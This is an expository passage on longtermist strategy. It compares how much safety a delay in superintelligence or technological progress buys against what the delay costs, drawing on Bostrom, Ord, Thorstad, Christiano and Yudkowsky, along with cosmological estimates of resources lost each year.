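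An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 30 percent risk, and that a friendly superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is

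1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37, or 37 percent.

Superintelligence should come first here even though it is three times as dangerous.

In the 2014 book, Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If waiting until after nanotechnology gave researchers enough time to cut the 30 percent risk to 20 percent, the total risk would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 percent, and the later date would be slightly safer. He thought the risk would probably fall over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognized the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and most of their best ideas were less than about ten years old. Countries might also become more peaceful and better at cooperating.

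By then he no longer thought that superintelligence should come early. He wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but he thought that as long as it did, the date might not matter much from an impersonal point of view, and later would probably be safer. Advanced nanotechnology still does not exist, while AI has progressed very quickly, so events have so far followed the order he preferred. The slow progress of nanotechnology also weakens the old reason for haste, which was to develop superintelligence first.

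Governments may find it hard to change the order in which technologies arrive when work on one leads to another, a link Bostrom called a "technology coupling". Someone might want uploading to come before AI, for example, because a copy of a human mind would have human motives. But research on copying brains might first produce machines that nobody fully understands, which imitate parts of a brain but lack human motives. Bostrom expected such machines to be less safe than AI designed from scratch.

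Even if uploading came first, people could still build AI afterwards, so they would have to survive two transitions. The uploads could help with the second one if they ran 100,000 times as fast as a human brain and had a six-month lead over their rivals, because they could then spend the equivalent of 50,000 years working on AI safety. Bostrom found it very unclear which path carried more total risk, and tentatively opposed extra funding for uploading.

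### Dangers of waiting and dangers of crossing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk grows with the time spent exposed to it, like a soldier's risk of being shot while his head is above a parapet. A step risk comes from making a transition, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. The background hazard consists of state risks such as asteroids and nuclear war, while the transition to superintelligence is a step risk.

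Faster progress reduces the total background hazard, since people spend less time exposed to it before they have better protection. It does not make the transition safer and may leave less time to prepare. Bostrom thought the background hazard was low enough that an existential catastrophe was very unlikely if technology stayed as it was for ten years. He also thought ten more years of preparation might make the transition considerably safer. He concluded that the pace of progress matters mainly because it affects how well prepared people are when they reach the dangerous steps.

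Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, doubted that the background hazard is so low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of a civilization around any of them, so something must prevent nearly every star from producing a civilization that spreads visibly through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a superintelligence that turns on its makers and expands, because other civilizations would have noticed the expansion. It might instead be a danger that comes before AI, which would make waiting riskier than Bostrom thought.

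The obstacle could also lie in the past, perhaps because life hardly ever begins. One member of the reading group argued that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which suggests that the hard step is behind us. Another noted that an AI could destroy its makers and never leave their planet. The absence of visible alien civilizations is therefore weak evidence that humanity should hurry, especially since nobody can say which danger it would be escaping.

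The number of years that preparation takes can vary. Bostrom considered *cognitive enhancement*, or making people more intelligent, which would speed up both AI and safety research. If people needed several decades of experience to learn to live in peace, making them smarter would help them develop new weapons sooner but not learn peace any faster. But he thought controlling a superintelligence was mainly a problem of foresight and theory. Smarter people might solve more of it in less time, while AI development would still depend partly on slow trial and error. So he favored faster progress in cognitive enhancement, although it would probably make superintelligence arrive sooner.

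His later work makes this less convincing. In the timing models he published in 2026, he assumes that safety research advances fastest once researchers have a powerful system to test. If that is right, safety also depends on experience, so intelligence is a poorer substitute for time.

Bostrom thought, by contrast, that slower progress in computer hardware would probably be better from an impersonal point of view. Faster chips would bring AI sooner, and they might let people build it by brute force, without understanding how it works. They could also make the transition more sudden. If the chips are already far more powerful than they need to be when someone finds the right program, the program can improve very quickly, leaving people little time to correct mistakes.

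For people now alive, who may not survive a long wait, he thought faster hardware was probably better after all. He thought the case for hurrying was strongest for technologies that could extend their lives. *Superintelligence 27* adds that this changes once people have even a modest chance of living much longer through some specific technology, because they then have more to lose from a catastrophe and should be more careful about trading safety for speed.

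Bostrom makes the same division in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where he considers whether developers should share their code, data and safety techniques. He found that the long-term answer may depend on whether the aim is to help the present generation or everyone who will ever live, though some kinds of openness are plausibly good for both.

### When one more argument reverses the answer

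Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave at Oxford, compared such problems to finding the way through a forest. A hiker who works out exactly how much water to carry is wasting the effort if the magnet in the compass has come loose. Bostrom called a discovery of this kind a *crucial consideration*, meaning one that calls for a major change of direction instead of a small correction. Several can come one after another, each reversing the last. He gave this example about funding nanotechnology:

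1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because armies or terrorists could use it to make weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there before irresponsible ones.
4. Don't add any funding, because the responsible people are already ahead and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
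5. Start a large project immediately, because nobody will prepare seriously until one is under way.
6. Don't fund it, because superintelligence or widespread surveillance might arrive first and reduce the danger.
7. Don't oppose it either, because a small group can hardly slow it down and would lose the goodwill of the scientists who could add safeguards.

The fifth step, which comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, is that starting a project sooner can give people more time to prepare for the technology it produces. Suppose a project that starts now would take 20 years, while one that starts ten years from now would take 15, because it could build on better technology. If people prepare only while a project is running, starting now gives them five more years to prepare, even though the technology arrives five years sooner. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a map of the book's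 arguments, includes a version of this as a reason against slowing the development of superintelligence. The argument fails if people start to prepare before the project begins, or if they still ignore the danger after it has begun.

Bostrom saw no reason to think that the seventh step would be the last. He suspected that these reversals happen often to utilitarians because most of what they care about lies in the far future, which nobody has experienced. By contrast, people who want a healthy family and a good career can learn from the billions who have wanted the same things.

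He still gave his best guesses. He favored faster progress on controlling AI and on international cooperation, and slower progress on nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He wanted AI itself to arrive "a little bit slower" than it otherwise would. He couldn't tell whether faster economic growth was good or bad, and people who had thought hard about the question disagreed with each other.

If growth may be harmful, ordinary good work may be too. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues no longer enter each address by hand. The most important effect might be that AI arrives very slightly sooner, in which case the secretary has probably made the world worse. He took this as a sign of how little anyone understands these questions, and advised people to avoid irreversible actions and to change their minds less than the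 newest argument seems to justify. That advice also applies to differential technological development, since a group that slows the wrong technology may do more harm than one that slows none.

### How fast, or where to

So far the choice has been between technologies, but laws, customs and moral beliefs can also affect the distant future. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, distinguished three kinds of benefit that a good action can have:

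- *Proximate benefits* are the fairly predictable ones that people usually have in mind, such as a child's recovery from blindness.
- *Speeding up development* makes something happen earlier. If the child grows up to work, the country's economy may grow very slightly faster.
- *Trajectory changes* alter the course of history itself. Preventing extinction is an extreme example, and saving a species of dolphin that people love would be a much smaller one.

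Most inventions only speed up development. Without Thomas Edison, people would still have had light bulbs, only a little later. The United States Constitution is different, because a different group of men could easily have written a different document, and the actual one is hard to change. Beckstead also mentioned the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use mainly because others learned it first. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a later entry on the EA Forum, added to the definition that trajectory changes must be "sticky", meaning that their influence lasts.

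Bostrom had argued that survival matters more than speed. Beckstead accepted this as plausible but pointed out that it doesn't show that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve the distant future. Extinction would be far worse than a social norm that makes everything one millionth worse forever, but working on the norm might still do more good if it is much easier to change or nobody else is trying. He concluded that the astronomical waste argument supports improving humanity's trajectory in general. A follow-up post, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, adds that the improvement may be in the quality of people's lives rather than their number, which matters to anyone who doubts that a larger population is better.

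This gives more weight to broad projects, such as better education, science and political institutions. Few people can say in advance which small change will last, and Beckstead remarked that nobody could have predicted the long-term effects of Jesus's life. He thought a general improvement in people's judgment might produce many useful, unplanned changes. But this uncertainty also makes broad projects hard to defend. A school reformer can hardly know whether a reform will matter in a thousand years, or whether its effect will be good. Progress in tracking asteroids is easier to measure, because engineers can estimate how many are still undiscovered.

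Bostrom replied by e-mail that a philosopher can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until only "do what is best" is left and the principle has reached "perfect sterility". He added that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes under his definition, which includes permanent confinement to a radically worse future. He also denied that his rule favored direct methods like asteroid defense over indirect ones. They still differ on how much weight to give lasting changes too small to count as catastrophes, though Bostrom agreed that values and cooperation might affect the long-term outcome by degrees.

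Both ranked mere speed low. *Speeding up development*, another EA Forum entry, explains that "where we end up" matters more than "how fast we get there".

### What a year of progress is worth

Ord expressed this comparison mathematically. He plots how much value each year contains, and advancing progress by one year shifts the curve to the left by a year. The area under the curve for the coming year then disappears, because people skip straight to the conditions of the year after.

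If the end stays on the same date, the shift also opens a gap on the right, which an extra year at the final level fills. The total therefore changes by

(final value − present value) × time gained.

If the end moves a year closer as well, there is no gap to fill, and the change is

−(present value × time gained).

Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

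Progress would not really jump ahead overnight, but this makes little difference. Suppose people achieve eleven years' worth of progress in ten. They pass through the same stages as they otherwise would, but spend a little less time in each. Altogether they still lose about a year of life at roughly the present level.

A lasting *speed-up* is a much larger change. If people permanently achieved in 100 years what would otherwise take 101, they would be one year ahead after a century and about ten years ahead after a thousand years. If the end date is fixed, the gain is the total time saved multiplied by the difference between the final value and the average value. If the speed-up also brings the end forward, people instead lose that amount of time at the average value.

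The table compares these changes for an imaginary future of a million years. A year is worth 1 now, 10 at the end and 8 on average, so the whole future is worth 8 million. The table omits the risk that humanity dies out soon, because that risk would shrink all the results by the same proportion.

| Change | Effect on total value |
|---|---|
| One-year advancement, fixed end | +9 |
| One-year advancement, end also a year sooner | −1 |
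| 1 percent speed-up, fixed end | about +20,000 |
| 1 percent speed-up, end also sooner | about −79,000 |
| Chance of survival higher by one part in a million | +8 |
| Chance of survival up from 80 to 81 percent | +100,000 |
| Every future year 1 percent better | +80,000 |

If humanity's future lasts a million years, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks improving the chance of survival is far easier, because advancing everything by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

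If the future lasted a billion years at the same levels, the advancement would still be worth 9, but the same improvement in survival would be worth 8,000. Bostrom's exchange rate rests on the same reasoning, but Ord also allows that speeding up progress could have negative value.

Speed-ups look much better than advancements in the table, but true speed-ups may be rare. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so without the first farmers, others would have started farming later. The first farmers may have advanced history without permanently changing its pace. Ord thinks the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, is a better candidate for a speed-up. The same doubt applies to making every future year better, because later generations might have made the improvement anyway. Preventing extinction is less open to this doubt, since nobody can undo extinction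 later.

The formula for a fixed end also implies that advancing progress could reduce total value. If civilization declines as the last stars burn out, its final years may be worth less than the present ones, and moving the whole curve to the left brings the decline forward too. It would be better to reach the peak sooner without changing the date of the decline. The gain is then the peak value minus the present value, multiplied by the time gained. Ord points out that Bostrom had this kind of advancement in mind in 2003, when he counted the lives lost while stars shine unused.

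The value of the present also matters. If it were negative, skipping a year would be good even if the end came sooner. Someone might think it is negative because so many animals suffer on farms. In an EA Forum discussion, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, Ord explained that he meant his curve to measure only the value of humanity, so including the animals would require a different curve.

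### Does progress bring the end closer?

In his 2024 essay, Ord uses these results to question the usual case for progress. Historians have shown that progress has, on average, made life longer, freer and more prosperous, but this evidence can't show whether progress will also bring humanity's end closer. Faster research would bring the end closer if the cause is a weapon yet to be developed, but would not change the date if the cause is the Sun burning out. Ord does not say which is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad.

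Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models usually assume an endless future. In such a future, progress can always be brought forward without running out. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which later investors pay the earlier ones and the debt never comes due.

Ord mentions a promising defense of progress in a footnote. Nobody has to be sure that the end is fixed, because the final years may be so much better than the present. Let q be the chance that the end is fixed. Advancing progress by a year then has an expected value of

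q × final value − present value,

which is positive if q is greater than the present value divided by the final value. If the last years are ten times as good as this one, a 10 percent chance is enough. If they are a million times as good, because people have settled many stars, a one-in-a-million chance is enough. Anyone who accepts the numbers in Bostrom's 2003 paper therefore has good reason to think that a uniform advance would be worth something. It would still matter far less than a slight change in the chance of survival.

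The result also depends on whether skipping a year avoids that year's danger. If the danger comes from passing through a stage of technology, as with the minefield, moving faster doesn't avoid it, and people lose a year for nothing. But if the danger comes from time spent at the present stage, like the soldier's at the parapet, skipping a year makes them safer. In the million-year example, the rest of the future is worth 8 million times as much as this year, so skipping the year would be worthwhile if it removed a risk greater than one in 8 million. Ord's argument against progress is therefore strong if the risks come from transitions, but weak if the background hazard is substantial and progress would end it.

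Defenders of progress in general, many of whom belong to a movement called *progress studies*, have offered few direct answers to Toby Ord's argument. When someone on the movement's forum asked for *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, the one answer pointed to work by Leopold Aschenbrenner on economic growth and existential risk. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* calls Ord's argument "powerful" and grants that the case for faster progress is much less clear for anyone who does not discount the future.

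Ord considers several other replies himself:

- People may simply prefer good things sooner. This would justify faster progress even if it shortened the future, but only by giving less weight to the people who live at the end. Ord doubts that supporters of progress want to rest their case on this.
- Progress could protect humanity from natural disasters and so make its future longer. But fossils suggest that the natural risk of extinction is below one in a thousand per century, which leaves little to gain, while technology seems to have created larger risks of its own.
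- Societies may need steady growth to remain stable. If so, faster growth would help a stagnant economy but might not help one that is already growing at 5 percent a year.
- Stagnation may be worse than progress. Ord's argument leaves this untouched, because he compares progress with the same progress a year earlier, and not with a world that stands still. People may still have good reason to protect science from collapse even if they have none to hurry it.

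If advancing all progress by a year would do harm, but advancing some kinds would do good, then anyone who answers Ord by supporting only the good kinds has to accept that advancing the rest would do even more harm than advancing everything. Ord suspects that moral and institutional progress are among the good kinds. He also accepts that it might be right to delay scientific, technological and economic progress, without which nuclear weapons and climate change would not have been possible.

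## How much of the future a year of delay costs

How much delay a given gain in safety justifies depends on the share of all attainable value that a year's delay removes. The earlier calculations assumed a future of a billion years, so each year of delay would remove about a billionth of that value. Estimates from cosmology make the loss smaller, but some assumptions about risk make it millions of times larger, and others make it zero.

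### Galaxies moving out of reach

Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A spacecraft or ray of light that sets out for a group too far away will never arrive, because the space ahead of it keeps stretching. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region that people can still influence the "affectable universe". It has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years and contains roughly 20 billion galaxies.

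Measured in today's distances, the radius shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about three times the share of the radius:

3 × 1/16,500,000,000 = 1/5,500,000,000.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. It comes to about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, considered whether such losses should push humanity into a desperate rush, and concluded that they should not, because only the relative loss matters. His estimates for longer delays show how slowly it builds up. The last column gives the rise in the chance of success, starting from 80 percent, that would make up for the loss:

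| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Rise that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.016 percentage points |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.16 points |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.6 points |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 20 points, to certain success |
| 10 billion years | 80% | No rise is enough |
| 150 billion years | All but the Local Group | No rise is enough |

If delay had no other downside, raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent would justify waiting more than 60 million years, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million.

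The speed of the spacecraft matters far more than the date of departure. At a tenth of light speed, people could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at light speed. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that probes that left now and then coasted could reach 116 million bright galaxies at 50 percent of light speed, 762 million at 80 percent, and 4.1 billion at 99 percent. An engine that raised the speed from 80 to 99 percent would multiply the number of reachable galaxies by more than five, and waiting a million years for it would lose only one galaxy in 5,000.

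The launch need not take long. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined machines that take Mercury apart in 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to send fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within their range. Each probe would carry a 30-gram device that could build copies of itself on arrival. If this is feasible, delaying the technology by a year would delay settlement by roughly a year.

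These estimates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps the same density forever. The measurements Ord cites are consistent with this but do not rule out other possibilities. If dark energy grows denser, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which would leave people much less time. If the expansion stops accelerating, there may be no limit on the number of galaxies people can reach.

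### Starlight and colder computers

The loss from letting stars burn depends on what future people can use as fuel. If they can only collect starlight, a year's delay wastes about one part in 5 billion of the Sun's remaining light. It wastes a much smaller share of the light from the smallest stars, which will burn for trillions of years.

But most of a star's energy never leaves it as light. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass, while matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7 percent. The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. A civilization that could turn 5.7 percent of the Sun's mass into energy would get about 10⁴⁶ joules, and would lose about one part in 850 billion of that for each year the Sun shines unused.

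Energy may also be more useful later. A computer that erases one bit of information has to release heat, and the minimum is

kT ln 2,

where k is a physical constant and T is the temperature of the place where the heat goes. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, the effective temperature will fall for about 1.4 trillion years, to a floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy could then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

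In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković concluded from this that a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible should expand early, secure its resources, and then lie dormant until the universe is cold. They suggested that this might be why nobody has seen any aliens. If they are right about waiting, whatever people do in the first billion years will be a negligible part of the total, so losing one of those years hardly matters. A year's delay would still put some galaxies out of reach, but they remain only about one in 5 billion of those we could otherwise reach, however much each galaxy is worth.

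Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a civilization has no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the computer. Waiting would help if that entropy could only go into the background radiation, as the original argument assumes. But the universe today has many hot bodies near cold ones, and an engine running between two such bodies can power the erasure and push the entropy into the cold one. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, not on the background temperature.

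By this reasoning, waiting brings no benefit until the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all such differences. Bennett and colleagues add that a civilization would have another reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter that seems useless, because it could build containers that trap radiation for use as a cold store.

This reply removes the reason to lie dormant but barely changes how much is lost by starting late. On both accounts, total computing depends on the stock of usable resources rather than on how long people spend using it, so a year's delay loses whatever share of that stock disappears during the year. Ord also treats the enormous gain from cold as an upper limit, since it may be impossible to build computers that work reliably at such temperatures.

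### What other civilizations would use

So far these estimates assume that anything humanity leaves behind goes to waste. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to a series of online essays from 2025, questions this with two hypotheses:

- Spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them.
- Humanity's civilization would create about as much value as the others.

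A later essay in the series, *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, estimates that if humanity never spread into space, other civilizations would take at least 84 percent of the resources it would have used. This estimate applies to never expanding at all, not to a year's delay.

If both hypotheses are true, extinction would lose only 16 percent of what it seems to. Delay may also lose less, because others may use the galaxies that humanity reaches too late. If both losses shrink by the same proportion, the exchange rate between safety and delay does not change. The case for safety is weakest if other civilizations replace 84 percent of what extinction would lose but none of what delay would lose. An extra percentage point of safety would then justify waiting about 10 million years instead of 60 million.

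The 84 percent estimate warrants caution. Nobody has observed another civilization, and the estimate depends on the disputed view that people should choose as if they were also choosing for exact copies of themselves elsewhere in the universe. The second hypothesis starts from the idea that humanity is probably typical, which is weak evidence about the value of other civilizations.

Even so, the series suggests that if other civilizations would make good use of the resources, people should worry less about dying out and more about spreading a bad civilization, for example one run by AI with harmful goals. That civilization would occupy galaxies that others might have used well.

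For someone who cares about humanity's own share, rivals make delay more expensive. Suppose the nearest civilizations are D light-years away, everyone expands at a fraction f of the speed of light, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it. If humanity starts a year late, its neighbors gain f light-years, and the border moves toward Earth by half of that. Humanity's territory has a radius of about D/2, so the share of its volume that it loses is

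3 × (f/2)/(D/2) = 3f/D.

If the neighbors are a billion light-years away and expand at nearly the speed of light, the yearly loss is one part in 330 million, about 15 times the loss from the expansion of space. An extra percentage point of safety would still justify a wait of about 4 million years. The yearly loss would reach one part in a million only if the neighbors were 3 million light-years away, not much farther than the Andromeda galaxy.

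### When progress levels off

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason to think that speed matters little in the long run. Progress improves people's lives now and leads to more progress, but he thought that it has to stop long before civilization ends, and that people after that will live equally well whether their ancestors advanced quickly or slowly. If someone had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but everything afterward would just have happened a hundred years earlier. Christiano therefore thought it much more important to change which kinds of progress come first than to speed up all of them.

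Economic growth seems bound to level off. An economy that grew by 1 percent a year for ten thousand years would become about 10⁴³ times as large. The affectable universe has at most about 10²³ stars, so each star would have to support 10²⁰ times as much economic activity as the whole world does today.

Ord answered that a plateau does not make earlier progress worthless. If people eventually live on billions of billions of worlds, reaching that level a year sooner could add a year of life on all of them, which would be very valuable. But a longer plateau makes survival more valuable without increasing the value of the extra year. Christiano's argument therefore shows that survival matters more than speed, but faster progress would be harmful only if it also brought the end closer. Ord was not sure that people would ever reach a plateau, mainly because they might not survive that long.

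One of Christiano's readers objected that some dangers, such as an asteroid or a hostile alien fleet, would arrive at the same time however advanced humanity was. Christiano put the chance of such events below 0.01 percent a year. The reader replied that even 0.01 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years. At that rate, a year of delay would reduce the expected future by one part in 10,000, which is 500,000 times the loss from galaxies drifting out of reach as space expands.

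### If the danger never ends

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization is h every year, forever. The future then lasts 1/h years on average, even if the stars burn for much longer. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 0.01/h years to that average. People must also survive each year of waiting, so this is roughly the longest delay that the extra percentage point can justify.

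| Yearly hazard (h) | Average length of the future | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Worth of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.004% | 1 year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 37% | 10 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 10,000 years |

Even at one in a million, the longest worthwhile delay is a thousand times shorter than Bostrom's 10 million years.

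Delay has a very different effect if the hazard begins only after the transition to advanced technology, perhaps because it comes from weapons that nobody could build before. If p is the chance of a safe transition and h is the annual hazard after it, the future after the transition has an expected length of p/h years, whether it begins now or a century from now. Delay moves its beginning and its expected end by the same amount. If nothing else sets a deadline, delay doesn't reduce the expected years, and any gain in safety is worth any wait.

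A distant deadline hardly changes this. If the deadline is a billion years away and the hazard is one in a million a year, almost no civilization would survive long enough to lose its last year to it. The expansion of space also sets a kind of deadline, but each year of delay loses at most about one part in 5 billion of the future that way, and less if people are unlikely to last long enough to reach the farthest galaxies.

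The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used models of this kind to challenge the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He found that, across a range of assumptions, the case for reducing a risk tends to get weaker as the risk gets larger, contrary to what people often assume, because a high risk in every century leaves less of a future to save.

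In the simplest model Thorstad considers, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century. If people survive this century, the expected length of their future is five centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries, or ten years. If the risk is 2 percent in every century, the expected length is 50 centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 centuries. In either case, removing this century's risk completely would add only one century.

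Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticized the usual calculations on these grounds:

- They use the total risk over a very long time instead of the risk in one period. People today can make this century safer, but they have much less control over the millions of centuries that might follow.
- They ignore background risk. A civilization with a yearly hazard of only one in 100 million has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years.
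- They neglect population dynamics, the ways in which the number of people changes over time.

A permanent risk of extinction can greatly reduce the number of expected lives saved by lowering existential risk now. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if humanity could last a billion years on Earth, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million expected lives. With a permanent one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year, the expected future shrinks to a million years, and the same reduction saves a hundred thousand expected lives.

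The third criticism affects comparisons between existential risk and ordinary charity more than it affects the exchange rate between safety and speed, because population size cancels out of that rate. A permanent hazard does change the rate, because it shortens the future without making the next year less dangerous.

### If the danger is short

On the blog Practical Ethics, Thorstad identified only one viable way to believe both that risk is very high now and that reducing it has astronomical value. This is to assume that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He considers this assumption questionable.

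For a small reduction in present risk to be worth a million years, the danger has to be short and the safety afterward almost complete. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and one in a million in each later century. The future after this century would then last 100 million years on average, so reducing the present risk by one percentage point is worth a million years. If the risk instead stays at 20 percent per century for ten centuries, the same reduction is worth only about 134,000 years, because people still have to survive nine more dangerous centuries. If the danger lasts one century but the later risk falls only to one in a thousand per century, the reduction is worth 1,000 years.

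Settling space is one reason to expect such a fall. Ord compares a civilization spread over many worlds to a species, which can survive the death of any of its members. If each of ten worlds had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing them all would be about one in 10 million. Armstrong and Sandberg thought a civilization could launch its probes within a few decades of acquiring dangerous technologies. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), a critique of Thorstad, Rendall wrote that tackling one risk after another would not be enough, and that humanity needs "a real game-changer".

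Space settlement would protect people only from disasters that stay in one place. A war or a destructive ideology could spread from world to world, and a hostile superintelligence could follow people wherever they went. Ord expects that such threats will no longer be able to spread between groups of galaxies once the expansion of space has isolated them, but that will take about 150 billion years. He also points out that the settlers' values might change so much that they abandoned their civilization's original aims, though the change could be for the better.

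Research could reduce the danger even if everyone stayed on Earth. According to a comment in the EA Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, safety research reduces the risk exponentially in Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth, and the model assumes that it does so quickly. If safety research reduced the risk more slowly, growth alone might not end the danger.

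The future is worth much more if the period of danger is short, but that alone doesn't determine how much is lost by delay. A risk of 20 percent a century is about 0.22 percent a year. If that risk comes from nuclear war, engineered diseases and other present dangers, and lasts until superintelligence arrives, each year of waiting loses about 1/450 of the expected value of the future. This is more than ten million times the yearly loss from the expansion of space. Raising the chance of a safe transition from 80 to 81 percent would then justify a delay of only about five and a half years.

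But if the 20 percent is the risk of the transition itself, waiting does not add to it. If the only other danger is a natural hazard of one in 100,000 a year, reducing the transition risk by the same percentage point would justify a delay of about 1,240 years.

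## Whether delay makes success more likely

The exchange rate shows how much delay a gain in safety is worth, but not whether delay would produce that gain. If superintelligence would be just as dangerous ten years from now as today, waiting would gain people nothing and expose them to ten more years of every other danger.

### The 2013 dispute over economic growth

On LessWrong in 2013, Yudkowsky asked whether slow economic growth might be good news. He had long regarded growth as one of the main sources of human welfare, and still thought this a good first approximation. But he expected the distant future to depend on whether people built friendly AI before unfriendly AI, and he thought a richer world would speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

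Yudkowsky's argument starts from the difference between work that is easy to divide and work that isn't. Clerks can split up a hundred books and copy them all at once, but a hundred mathematicians can't prove a theorem a hundred times faster than one if each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky thought engineers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces, and use faster computers to make up for what they didn't understand. A friendly AI would need a theory of how a machine can keep its goals while it improves itself, which he expected to require a long sequence of insights.

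Suppose that building an AI takes 2,000 researcher-years of work, which any number of researchers can share, and that the theory takes 20 consecutive steps of a year each. With 80 researchers, the AI is ready in 25 years, five years after the theory. If growth doubles the number of researchers, the AI is ready in 12.5 years, but the theory still takes 20.

Yudkowsky therefore preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035. He asked whether a good person should welcome or avoid a chance to increase economic growth. He did not suggest spending money to slow the economy, which he thought would achieve little and could be risky. But he was reluctant to promote his own ideas for raising growth, because he thought they would make everyone worse off if they worked.

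Paul Christiano answered that this argument depended on a long list of claims, none of them more than 50 percent likely. He put the chance that all of them were true below 1 percent, and expected growth to have only a small effect on AI safety even if they were.

Yudkowsky called this an "unpacking fallacy". By listing enough things that have to happen first, anyone can make an event look improbable, even a moon landing that has already taken place. He thought the list came down to three claims, and gave his own odds for each:

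- The long-term future will depend on the goals of a self-improving AI (between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favor).
- Friendly AI needs more work in sequence than unfriendly AI does (between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1).
- If the future depends on AI in this way, growth today matters to it mainly by changing how much AI research people do (at least 10 to 1).

Multiplying the odds gives a chance of roughly 50 to 66 percent. One reader looked for psychological research on unpacking, or splitting a claim into parts, and found that people think a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from natural causes. Unpacking evidently changes people's estimates, but the experiments don't show which estimates are better.

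Christiano also gave reasons to favor faster growth. He argued that speeding up everything equally would make no difference, but that growth speeds up some things less than others. It does not speed up aging or natural disasters, and it probably makes wars and accidents more frequent by less than it accelerates the economy. A faster-growing world would therefore have fewer wars before reaching any given technology. People would also learn more in the same lifetime, and he expected better-educated people to be more likely to hold back an unsafe AI.

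Yudkowsky replied that people face the decision to hold back an AI at a certain level of technology, and that faster growth leaves them less time to think before they reach it. He imagined that the progress from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that people had 2013's wealth and technology in 2003. He admitted that it was much harder to say whether that world would be better placed.

They also disagreed about whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew everyone else, which Christiano thought fairly unlikely. They left that question aside. Yudkowsky wrote that the debate had made him doubt his conclusion, though he still held it.

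Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought that growth would have the opposite effect on research. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided up. For example, a self-driving car gives a researcher more hours to think, and even a better coffee cup lid saves a little time. Grace's argument works if growth mainly makes each researcher more productive, but not if it mainly increases the number of AI researchers, as Yudkowsky expected.

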